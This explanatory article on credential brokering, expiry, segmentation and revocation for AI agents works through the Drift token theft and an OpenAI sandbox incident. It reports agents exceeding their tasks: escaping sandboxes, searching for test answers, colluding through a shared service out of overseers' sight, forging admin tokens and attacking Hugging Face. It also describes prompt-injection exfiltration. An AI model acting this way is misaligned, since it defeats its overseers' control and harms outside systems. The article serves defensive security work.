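# Brokered, short-lived and revocable access for AI agents, and how it limits the spread of a compromise

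## How agents get access and how one compromise spreads

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or calling another company's web service. To act on another system, the agent needs a network path to it and a credential, which is any secret or token that the system accepts as proof of authorisation. Credentials include passwords, API keys and the tokens behind a "connect your account" button. Anyone who takes control of the agent can use its credentials, and the agent itself can misuse them if it goes beyond what its user asked for.

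Brokered, short-lived and revocable access is designed so that losing control of one agent does as little damage as possible. A separate service decides whether to give the agent credentials, which cover only the job at hand. The credentials expire soon, and an administrator can revoke them earlier. Most of this is old, and engineers developed large parts of it in the 1980s for people using shared workstations. Two incidents in 2026 made it urgent for agents. In the one in OpenAI's research sandbox, the weak points were a shared credential and a shared service. In the other, at Hugging Face in July, temporary credentials turned out to be renewable.

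A foothold is the first system an intruder controls. Lateral movement means using access gained on one system to reach others. Brokered, short-lived and revocable access is designed to limit lateral movement.

### Where the credentials sit

The agent runtime is the sandbox, container or virtual machine in which an agent's commands and generated code run. Credentials mostly get into it in ordinary ways. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), developers who follow many agent frameworks' guidance store their API keys as unencrypted environment variables. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts, and any code running inside that program can normally read it. Other keys are stored in configuration files, including those where cloud providers' command-line tools keep their logins.

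Some agents run with no enclosure. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Many frameworks run these scripts directly on the user's machine, where a skill can read environment variables and cloud credential files and use the network connection without being granted each permission individually. Permissions that a program has simply because of where it runs are called ambient authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about the automated pipelines that test and publish software, because an agent with access to such a pipeline can act through the pipeline's privileges as well as its own.

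An agent can also get access through a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. On the large cloud platforms, a machine can often request a token for its service account from a local address. Any process that can reach that address can get a token, even when a search of the disk finds no secret. Agents also get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account with another service without giving it the password. The application gets a token, and often a second, longer-lived token that it uses to get replacements.

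Users also paste keys straight into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a pasted key spreads into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all of which retain it. An injected instruction or an ordinary model error can later cause one of those copies to be used. If the key is a long-lived bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it without further proof of identity, a copy keeps working even for someone with no connection to the original agent or user. A sender-constrained token is harder to misuse if copied, because it works only together with a key held by the party it was issued to.

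### Why the runtime counts as readable

An agent runtime keeps secrets in its environment, as an ordinary server does. But while the server runs code that its owners wrote and reviewed beforehand, the agent runtime runs code that the model has just written in response to text that may have come from anywhere. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

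The early design of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, put generated code and credentials in one container. To expose the credentials, a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. Anthropic judged the obvious remedy, narrower tokens, insufficient as the main defence because choosing a "safe" scope means guessing what an increasingly capable model cannot do with it.

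Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites a prompt injection benchmark in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Those rates are good for a model but too high for an access control. They also cover only hostile text that arrives from outside. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt that included a request to send a cloud credentials file to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise tested only one prompt, so it doesn't measure an average rate, but the attack worked for a general reason. The instruction came from the user, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's intent could not detect it.

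The safe assumption is therefore that whoever steers the agent can read everything the runtime can read.

### Outsiders, and agents that exceed their task

An attacker can copy an agent's token and use it from another computer, or leave the token in place and manipulate the agent into making the requests. Sender-constrained tokens offer considerable protection against token theft if the attacker cannot get the matching key, but none against manipulation, because the requests come from the token's rightful holder.

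The other threat is an agent that does more than it was asked to, without any outside attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios built to measure this behavior. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent had authority to do, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed. Rashidi points out that the agent already had permission for every one of these actions, so an access check would have allowed them all.

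An agent that exceeds its task has nothing to steal, and its requests look like its normal work. Protecting secrets from theft does not restrain it. Giving it less to begin with does, and works against outsiders too. (Anthropic counts misuse by the agent's own user as a further category. For access design it resembles steering, since the receiving system sees valid requests either way.)

### Four controls

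Each step of lateral movement requires a credential that the next system accepts, a path to that system, and time to use them. The four controls differ in which of these they remove.

**Expiry** limits a credential's lifetime, which starts when it is issued. Once the credential expires, systems refuse it even if nobody has noticed that it was stolen. But the expiry time may not match the length of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may still be valid when its task is complete, or may expire halfway through. Any validity left after the task is standing access, meaning access that exists whether or not a current task needs it, though far less of it than a permanent API key provides.

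**Segmentation** removes paths a compromise could spread along, using network rules that let a machine reach only named destinations. For agents, the most important rules are those on egress, the traffic leaving a runtime or cluster. Allowing a destination also allows every function the service there offers, which is why Anthropic came to regard its list of allowed domains as a "capability grant". If a key leaves the runtime and the system it opens accepts connections from the open internet, rules on the runtime can't prevent the key from being used elsewhere.

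**Brokering** reduces the number of credentials an attacker can find in a compromised agent runtime. A broker is a service outside the runtime that decides on requests for access and then either issues a narrow credential or makes the call itself. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's own broker, which makes the calls itself, with 16 probes from inside the runtime. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, yet the probes found no credential in the environment variables, the usual file locations or the request as the calling code saw it, and none leaked to unrelated sites. This was a small functional check by a vendor, and it did not cover redirects or a compromised destination. The team also rated threats by expert judgement on a scale up to 25. With the broker, the rated risk of someone finding a credential in the runtime falls from 20 to 4, but the risk from a connection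 with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a token does not reduce its permissions.

**Revocation** means ending a credential or grant before it expires. Like expiry, it limits how long access lasts, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem and knowing what to cancel.

These ideas developed over about three decades. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988), in *Kerberos*, described a login system at MIT for users who had complete control of their workstations and could not be trusted to vouch for themselves. A central service issued tickets, each good for one client at one server for a set lifetime. Clients obtained these tickets using a master ticket that lasted eight hours. A year later, Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed granting rights "for a limited period of time" to keep copies of files consistent across a network. If a computer holding a lease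 crashed or lost its connection, the server only had to wait for the lease to end. Leases were not designed for security, but expiry is useful there for the same reason, because it ends access without anyone having to reach the holder. By 2020 the US standards institute NIST had made distrust of the internal network into a general doctrine called zero trust. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, started from the fact that an attacker who got past a traditional perimeter could then move laterally "unhindered". Their design grants access session by session, with the least privilege the task needs. A policy engine grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator issues the session credential and opens or shuts the connection. The agent broker descends directly from these two components.

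### How long a stolen token works

Let R be the remaining life of a token at the moment of theft, D the time until someone detects the theft, and P the time revocation then takes to reach every system that accepts the token. The thief can use it for

$$T = \min(R,\; D + P)$$

Suppose detecting a theft takes eight hours and revoking the token takes another half hour. A one-hour token stolen just after it is issued works for one hour, or for half an hour on average if it is stolen at a random point in its life. A one-week or one-year token works for eight and a half hours after the theft, unless it expires sooner. Once the remaining lifetime, R, exceeds the total time for detection and revocation, D + P, a longer lifetime doesn't give the thief any more time.

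The short lifetime saves seven and a half hours here, which is useful but far less than the difference between an hour and a year. The saving is larger when nobody detects the intrusion, because D then has no limit. The one-hour token still expires within the hour, while the other may work for a year. Short lifetimes therefore help most in organisations that are bad at noticing intrusions.

All of this assumes that the thief cannot get another token. If the thief can renew the token from the foothold, R drops out and the bound becomes D + P, so the one-hour token gives the same eight and a half hours of access as the one-year token. Kerberos partly solved this problem. A new ticket could not outlive the master ticket behind it, and after eight hours the user had to type a password again. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to type one. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*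 (2026) proposes a common arrangement in which a long-lived standing delegation from the owner authorises a short-lived credential for each run. If an intruder in the runtime can use the standing delegation, the short lifetime of each run's credential protects very little. Steiner and colleagues had already listed a version of this among their unsolved problems, asking how a user could let a server obtain other services on her behalf.

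P deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A Kerberos server checks a ticket with its own key instead of asking the issuer each time, so cancelling the user's account centrally does not by itself stop a ticket already in circulation. In any system built that way, P includes the wait for the last outstanding token to expire. The formula also covers only the stolen token, not what the thief made with it. A token may have been used to create another token or start a job that no longer checks the original, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes, and cancelling the original leaves those running. The extreme case is the theft of a signing key, the secret a service uses to make valid tokens. Whoever holds it can make new tokens until every system stops trusting the key.

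### How far a foothold reaches

The spread of a compromise depends on time and on which systems an attacker can reach from others. These connections can be drawn as a graph, with each system as a point and an arrow from one system to another if someone in control of the first could get into the second. Getting in takes both a usable credential and an open path.

Suppose an agent's runtime holds keys to four systems, and two of those systems each store keys to three more, with no overlap. An intruder in the runtime can reach the first four systems directly and the other six through the stored keys. That makes ten systems in all, though the agent's owner may believe the agent has access to only four.

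Now suppose a broker holds the four keys and gives the runtime one token, for the one system that the current task needs. In the worst case, that system stores three more keys and the token lets the intruder read them, so the intruder can reach four systems. Segmentation reduces this to one if it blocks connections from both the runtime and the first system to the three systems those keys open, and if those three accept no connections from the internet. The intruder still has the three keys but cannot use them.

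| Arrangement | Systems the intruder controls or can use |
|---|---|
| Four stored keys, open network | 10 |
| One task token, open network | 4 |
| One task token, onward paths blocked | 1 |
| Broker compromised, onward paths blocked | 5, including the broker |
| Broker compromised, open network | 11, including the broker |

The broker is a new target, and the runtime must be able to reach it. An intruder who compromises the broker also gets all four keys. The intruder then reaches five systems in total if the paths onward from the two key-storing systems are blocked, and eleven if they are not, which is one more than at the start of the exercise. A real broker would probably serve many agents and hold all their keys. Rose and colleagues warned of the same concentration in zero trust designs, where a compromised policy administrator could open access that policy would have refused, and an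 outage of the service that makes access decisions could stop the whole organisation from working.

An intruder steering the agent can also reach all four systems without compromising the broker, by having the agent request a token for each in turn. An agent that exceeds its task can do the same unprompted. If the broker grants every request from a recognised agent, the number of systems exposed rises from one back to four. Keeping it at one depends on the broker being able to tell which requests belong to the task.

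## The Drift chat agent, 2025: stolen long-lived tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024, according to The Record. Drift connects to a customer's other accounts, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their contacts, sales records and support tickets. In August 2025, intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data out of those Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This is the figure usually given for the incident, but it doesn't show how many of those organisations lost data.

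The intruders took the tokens from the cloud environment where Drift ran and used them from their own machines, so they did not need to trick the chat agent.

### A store of refresh tokens

An application such as Drift can get two tokens through OAuth, an access token and a refresh token. The application sends the access token with each request. When the access token expires, the application uses the refresh token to get a new one without anyone logging in. Under the default policy described in Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, a refresh token works indefinitely unless a user or administrator revokes it. An administrator can instead set a fixed lifetime or have the token expire after a period without use.

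This suits a chat agent that answers visitors at night, but it makes the refresh token a form of standing access, even when each access token is short-lived. A supplier holds refresh tokens for every customer that has connected its product, so an intruder who copies the token store gets into all of those customers' accounts. Drift concentrated credentials in the same way as a broker, though it was not one.

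### From a code repository to customers' secrets

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and published Mandiant's findings on its *Trust Center*. Mandiant dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June the intruders had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, where the company kept its code. They downloaded several repositories, used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and took secrets stored in environment variables. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's final summary does not explain it either.

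The boundary between Drift and Salesloft's main product seems to have held. Mandiant verified the segmentation and found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side.

Intruders began misusing the tokens by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The researchers judged that the intruders mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the intruders searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The stolen Drift tokens could therefore lead them to credentials for systems that had no connection to Drift.

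Support tickets can contain credentials. Cloudflare, a network-services company whose support-case text was stolen, does not ask customers to send secrets, but some paste keys or logs into a ticket while trying to fix a problem (Cloudflare, 2025). When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of the API tokens it issues to customers. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them and replaced them all. The intruders had evidently tried using a stolen token already. On 9 August, three days before they first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a Cloudflare API token that turned out to be invalid. Cloudflare does not know where they got it, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

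Revoking Drift's own tokens had no effect on these secrets. The intruders copied the tickets on 17 August, and Cloudflare replaced the 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August. It could not replace passwords or keys for other companies' services, so it had to rely on its customers to do that. It formally notified them on 2 September, sixteen days after the theft.

The damage also depended on each token's permissions. Drift's email tokens gave access only to the individual Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but Drift's Salesforce token also allowed bulk export of the text of support cases, which a chat agent seems unlikely to need.

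### Okta and the other customers

Okta, which sells login and identity software, was also a Drift customer, and the intruders had its token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how they tried to use the token to access the company's Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta allowed connections only from approved network addresses, and the intruders were connecting from elsewhere. Okta found the attempts when it checked its logs after hearing about the compromise, so the restriction had blocked them before anyone noticed.

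No restriction at Cloudflare stopped the intruders, who logged in from addresses at two commercial cloud hosts. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) confirms that the company also lost Salesforce data. Two other Drift customers were exposed differently, Elastic through Drift's email connection and Sophos (2025) as a user of Drift without a direct link to Salesforce.

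| Customer | Drift connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Salesforce, from approved addresses only | Attempts failed, no data lost |
| Cloudflare | Salesforce | Intruders copied support-case text containing 104 API tokens |
| Palo Alto Networks | Salesforce | Exposure of mostly business contacts, sales account records and basic case data |
| Elastic | Email | Exposure of one email account, no impact on Salesforce |
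| Sophos | No direct link to Salesforce | Much lower risk to customer data, by its own assessment |

Okta's result is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of which companies lost data. Okta can identify the stolen token, the failed attempts and the rule that blocked them, and the attempts matched the traces Google had published from the campaign. Cloudflare's logs show the same intruders succeeding at the same service where no such rule blocked them, so it is reasonable to conclude that the address restriction protected Okta's data.

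It is much less certain how often such restrictions would work. Estimating that would require knowing how many Drift customers had them and how many of those still lost data, which neither Google nor Salesloft published. Okta also sells products for protecting tokens, and companies with good news are more likely to publish it. The intruders had hundreds of other tokens to try, so they had little reason to persist with one that failed.

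The intruders might have got past Okta's address restriction if they had persisted. Drift's traffic came from a published set of addresses, and the intruders had been inside Drift's AWS environment, so they might have been able to send requests from an address that Okta trusted. Restricting a token to certain addresses protects against someone who copies it and uses it elsewhere, but not against someone who can operate the supplier's own machines. The sender-constrained tokens that Okta recommends have the same limit.

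A second theft followed in October, from Gainsight, another supplier connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost nothing. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls but describes no failed attempt on Okta's account this time, so this case is weaker evidence that they work. Okta claims only that the controls make attacks more expensive and "buy time" for defenders.

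Salesforce offered the restriction, but few customers benefited from it, partly because it took work to set up. Okta had to configure the rules for people as well as software, which meant moving all its employees onto a private network with fixed exit addresses. It could not do the same everywhere, because many online services do not offer the setting. Salesforce enforced address rules only where an administrator had configured them, and one of its options waived them for refresh tokens.

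The supplier also has to connect from predictable addresses. Drift and Gainsight had both declared theirs before the thefts, but some suppliers cannot. Conga's electronic-signature product does not always connect from the same address, so Conga tells customers to relax the address restriction. It also tells them to leave the refresh token valid until revoked. Limio recommends the same refresh-token setting so that its integrations stay connected. An administrator who followed either supplier's advice would be issuing the kind of token that the Drift intruders stole.

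### Twelve days of access

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft did not publish the tokens' lifetimes. If they had Salesforce's default setting, R in the time model had no limit, and the thieves' access lasted for D + P, the time to detect the theft and complete the revocation. Salesloft announced that it had detected the problem and revoked the connections on the same day, so D made up almost all of the delay. D was longer than twelve days because it runs from the theft, whose date Salesloft has not given.

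A fixed lifetime would have helped only if it was quite short. Salesforce recommends that refresh tokens expire after 90 days or less. Suppose Drift's tokens had each lasted exactly 90 days, with their remaining lives spread evenly between zero and 90 days when the misuse began. About 13% would have expired during the twelve days. The average time for which a thief could use a token in that period would have been

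$$12 - \frac{12^2}{2 \times 90} = 11.2 \text{ days}$$

With a seven-day lifetime, the average drops to three and a half days. But someone at every customer would have to log in again each week, which refresh tokens are meant to avoid.

Even very short token lifetimes might not have prevented the theft at Cloudflare. The intruders first logged in on the evening of 12 August, came back on three other days to study the account, and copied the support cases on 17 August. A token that lasted a day would have interrupted their preparation, but the copying took only three minutes and 22 seconds, less than the 15-minute lifetime that Salesforce recommends for an access token.

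The revocation of 20 August also missed some tokens. In its first notice, Salesloft told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruders had used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, nineteen days after their misuse. Salesloft could not centrally cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so it asked those customers to revoke each key at the service concerned. For those keys, P depended on how quickly each customer acted. Customers also learned late that they were victims. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare only on 23 August, three days after the mass revocation.

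### What the shutdown broke

After the revocation, Drift administrators only had to disconnect Salesforce, log in and authorise the connection again. Reconnecting put new tokens into Drift's environment, however, and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September. Salesloft has not reported the theft of any of the new tokens, but asking customers to reconnect so early was a risk.

Most of the disruption came later, as companies shut off systems they could not yet trust. By 29 August Salesforce had disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce and two of its other products, Slack and Pardot. It had also disconnected Salesloft's main product, although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity in those connections. Salesloft's users could still make calls and send emails, but the product stopped recording their activity in Salesforce. Updates no longer passed between the two systems,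 automated rules that relied on those updates stopped running, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) told customers of another sales product that they might see errors too.

Salesloft took Drift itself offline on 5 September, which removed the chat agent from customers' websites until 16 September. Many of its connections to other services took longer to return. Salesforce restored the connection to Salesloft's main product after Mandiant had verified the segmentation between the two products. If Salesloft could have proved that separation beforehand, the main product might have stayed connected. After the connection was restored, Salesloft's staff still had to reconcile each customer's data before it could sync again, and Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) marked the incident as resolved only on 29 October.

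Cloudflare, a Drift customer, disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, then restored them one by one with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly. In *LiveRamp’s Response to Salesloft’s Drift Security Incident*, Caserta (2025) told customers of LiveRamp, a data company that was among those affected, that it had decided to replace Drift rather than reinstall it.

Salesforce has since made suppliers responsible for more of the protection. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* set a deadline of 11 May 2026 for new controls on any partner's app used in more than two customers' live systems. Under these controls, refresh tokens must expire after 30 days without use. This would not have stopped the Drift thieves, because every use restarts the 30 days.

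The other changes are more useful. Under refresh-token rotation, each time the application renews its access, Salesforce issues a new refresh token and cancels the old one. Once Drift had renewed its access, a thief's copy of the old token would have stopped working. If the thief had renewed first, Drift's own renewal would have failed, which might have alerted someone. The supplier must also list the addresses, at most 256, from which its application may renew access. This gives customers some of Okta's protection without having to set it up themselves. It covers only renewals, so a stolen access token can still work from other addresses until it expires.

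Suppliers have had to rewrite software for this. Their applications must save each new refresh token and handle simultaneous requests, because one renewal can cancel the token that another is about to use. Users of one connector from Qlik, a data company, also had to change a setting and log in to Salesforce again by hand, as Bauernfeind explained on Qlik's support forum. Enforcement seems to have come later than the published deadline. Lightico told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the rules by 25 June, but Docusign (2026) was still deploying the controls in early August, almost a year after the Drift theft.

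## OpenAI's research sandbox, 2026: a shared credential and a shared service

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research sandbox went far beyond their tasks. No intruder was involved, unlike in the Drift case, where intruders copied tokens and used them from their own machines. The agents started with a credential OpenAI had given them and a service it had allowed them to reach. By 20 July, agents had reached the internet, broken into another company's systems and gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

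Most of what is known comes from a technical report published in August 2026 by OpenAI, the company whose controls failed. Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning, mostly for the week of 7 to 13 July, but their remit did not include the state of OpenAI's safeguards.

### The intended design

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, which isolates a program's files and processes from others on the same machine. The container held the tools an agent needs to use a computer, such as a command line, Python and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately, and many workloads had no direct internet access.

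An agent that writes software usually needs packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. OpenAI therefore put Artifactory, a service made by the software company JFrog, between the containers and the registries, and ran it on its own machines. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the registry, cached a copy and passed it on, so the container never had to contact the registry. Some workloads could also use a second service, WebCache, to get web content under central rules.

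OpenAI wanted this arrangement to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block prohibited destinations and show which model had done what on the network. It had to withstand unusually persistent agents, many of which were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that stop its public models from doing such work. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they later improvised. Most of the trouble therefore came from agents that had no legitimate way to succeed and kept trying other ways.

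### A broker without a broker's checks

Artifactory functioned as a broker, although OpenAI does not call it one. It ran outside the agent runtime, received requests and made the external calls itself. It lacked several properties that would have let it limit a misbehaving agent.

Many workloads logged in with the same credential. A shared credential shows that a request came from the research environment, but not which run sent it. An administrator who revokes the credential to cut off one run also cuts off every other run that uses it.

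OpenAI also doesn't describe any link between a request and the task behind it. An agent filling in a spreadsheet could apparently ask for the same things as one building a program. The outside review for the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives some idea of what this let through. The reviewers worked with OpenAI to examine the part of Artifactory's cache that agents used most for messages, which held about 20 million files and folders. Leaving aside the messages, under 5% of the entries looked like the product of ordinary use. This was an initial inspection of the worst-affected part of the cache, so the share of ordinary use across the whole service was probably higher. Even so, a broker that compared requests with tasks would have had reason to refuse many of them.

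Artifactory also had an outside connection, which the containers lacked, because it had to reach the registries. Anyone who could make it send a request to an address of their choice could use that connection too. This weakness, called server-side request forgery, is common in services that fetch things for their users. JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, and at least six describe the service making outbound requests that it should have refused. Five of those six concern the code for one particular kind of package or repository. Some of them may have played no part at OpenAI. But Artifactory is a poor choice for a security boundary because it supports many package formats, and each new format adds more code that fetches things from elsewhere.

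Finally, Artifactory did not separate its users from one another. Agents could see which packages other agents were fetching before any of them tried to communicate, as Wijk and colleagues found. The network rules may have blocked every direct connection between containers, but a service that all the agents can read and write joins each pair of them in two steps. Among $n$ agents, the number of pairs is

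$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through Artifactory in July, which makes roughly 720,000 pairs that OpenAI had intended to keep apart.

The shared service also limited the benefit of deleting a run's container when the run ends. Deletion removes everything the agent stored in the container, but whatever the agent had written to Artifactory stayed there, where the next run could find it.

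### From notes to administrator rights

Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability for this, because the shared credential allowed it. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes an upload credential "left behind", which agents turned into a shared memory. OpenAI, however, says it supplied the credential deliberately so that agents could install packages. It therefore could not withdraw the credential without finding another way to provide packages. Removing permission to upload might have stopped the notes in May, but it would not have stopped the ones in July, which needed only the permissions for installing a package.

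On 26 May agents used information from the notes and a request-forgery weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload got out through WebCache. They found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed on the public internet, and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI had provided WebCache so that workloads could get web content, but with somebody else's token the agents could also publish through it. This fits Anthropic's description of an allowed domain as a "capability grant".

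Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. The first revocation came on 5 July, forty days after agents first got out of the sandbox.

Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June through a flaw in the function that renews tokens. The function did not check signatures correctly, so a user with ordinary permissions could obtain a valid administrator token. Within 22 minutes agents had created two administrator accounts of their own, which did not depend on the first token remaining valid. They also installed scripts that let them run commands inside the service.

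On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but advised that the run did not have to stop. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders had found the administrator accounts by then.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Staff investigating the failure on 5 July found the unauthorised administrator access, which agents had held for about nine days. The staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

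The time model needs another term to describe this. D, the time to detection, ended when somebody noticed the problem, and P began when somebody started to revoke. At OpenAI a long interval separated the two. If W is the time between noticing and deciding to act, the bound becomes

$$T = \min(R,\; D + W + P)$$

For the first escape to the internet, D was short and W was about forty days. P was shorter still. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory online by 01:16 the next morning. That took under five and a half hours, and OpenAI could have acted as quickly in May.

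A short lifetime for the shared credential would have helped little, because OpenAI gave the credential to each new workload that needed packages. The notes would also have remained after the credential expired.

### Why the first revocation did not last

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI cancelled credentials, rebuilt the service and changed what agents could request from it. Each measure blocked some activity, but agents got around most of them within days.

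| OpenAI's measure, 5–6 July | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt Artifactory | Use of the credentials obtained in June | Other flaws that could lead to administrator rights |
| Removed the shared credential from new workloads | Requests made under the shared login | Functions that needed no login |
| Blocked the faulty token functions | The June route to an administrator token | Another function that issued tokens lasting a year |
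| Restricted the kinds of request agents could make | Three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July | Other requests that still led outside |

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had closed one way of misusing Artifactory's outside connection but had kept the connection, and agents found another weakness that let them use it.

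Removing the shared credential did not give each run its own identity either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that agents built a message channel on 8 July using a part of Artifactory that required no authentication. On 9 July Artifactory issued agents with anonymous access tokens that lasted a year. Anonymous access is a more extreme form of the shared credential, because an administrator has no individual login to revoke and can only close the function to everybody.

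It is unclear why the rebuilt service accepted anonymous requests. JFrog warns in its release notes that several of the flaws could combine into a critical attack if anonymous access is enabled, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it in production. OpenAI may have turned it on, but JFrog's advisories also list a flaw that could give an unauthenticated caller an anonymous token even when the setting was off.

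The year-long tokens probably did less damage than their lifetime suggests. Agents tried and failed to turn this access into administrator rights, and OpenAI does not name the tokens as a cause of the later break-ins. They were still a serious fault in a service that was supposed to have been secured three days earlier. A test run may last only a few days, but a year-long token keeps working for most of a year afterwards unless someone cancels it.

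Revocation also came too late to affect what the agents had learned. The agents that built the new message channel ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more and more as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Rebuilding Artifactory removed the old notes from the live service, but the new agents were already inclined to look for help there.

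JFrog concludes instead that speed of repair is now "the leading security factor", and notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog made the faulty product, so it has an interest in being judged by how fast it fixes things. The events of early July count against its argument, since OpenAI's rebuild took hours and agents were outside again two days later. Fast patching helps when a service has few unknown weaknesses left. Artifactory evidently had many, and OpenAI was testing models on their ability to find such weaknesses.

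The second round was much larger than the first. Wijk and colleagues report that between 8 and 13 July, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Outside the sandbox, the agents could pick up credentials that their containers had never held. The Hacker News reports that they used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. A broker that keeps an organisation's own secrets out of the runtime does not prevent this, because an agent that can reach the internet can use any working key that a stranger has published by mistake.

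### The stolen signing key

On 13 July agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory processed packages, ran their own code inside the service and copied its signing key. They used the key to make an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Half an hour later they were using the token to list the service's users, groups and permissions.

Anyone who holds a signing key can keep making tokens, so the R that matters after such a theft is the key's remaining life, however short-lived each token is.

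Nobody at OpenAI knew about the theft, so the key stayed in use. On 19 July, six days later, agents in a separate test run used it again. They were based on a different internal model from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next model. They found the key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone in the environment could read without logging in, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the key material to earlier agent activity. The agents made a new administrator token and had control of the service again.

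These agents did not have to steal the key again, because the shared service had carried it from one run to the next. Starting each run in a fresh container therefore gave no protection. The key also made the agents harder to find. OpenAI points out that agents able to make a new administrator credential whenever they need one do not have to leave a hidden program running, so there may be nothing on the machine for a defender to find.

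Deleting the material from the cache would not have been enough either, because an earlier run had already sent a copy of the key to an outside site. Agents stole the key a week after the first revocation, so the key was not the reason that revocation failed. But any later attempt to revoke tokens or close accounts would have failed for as long as Artifactory trusted the key.

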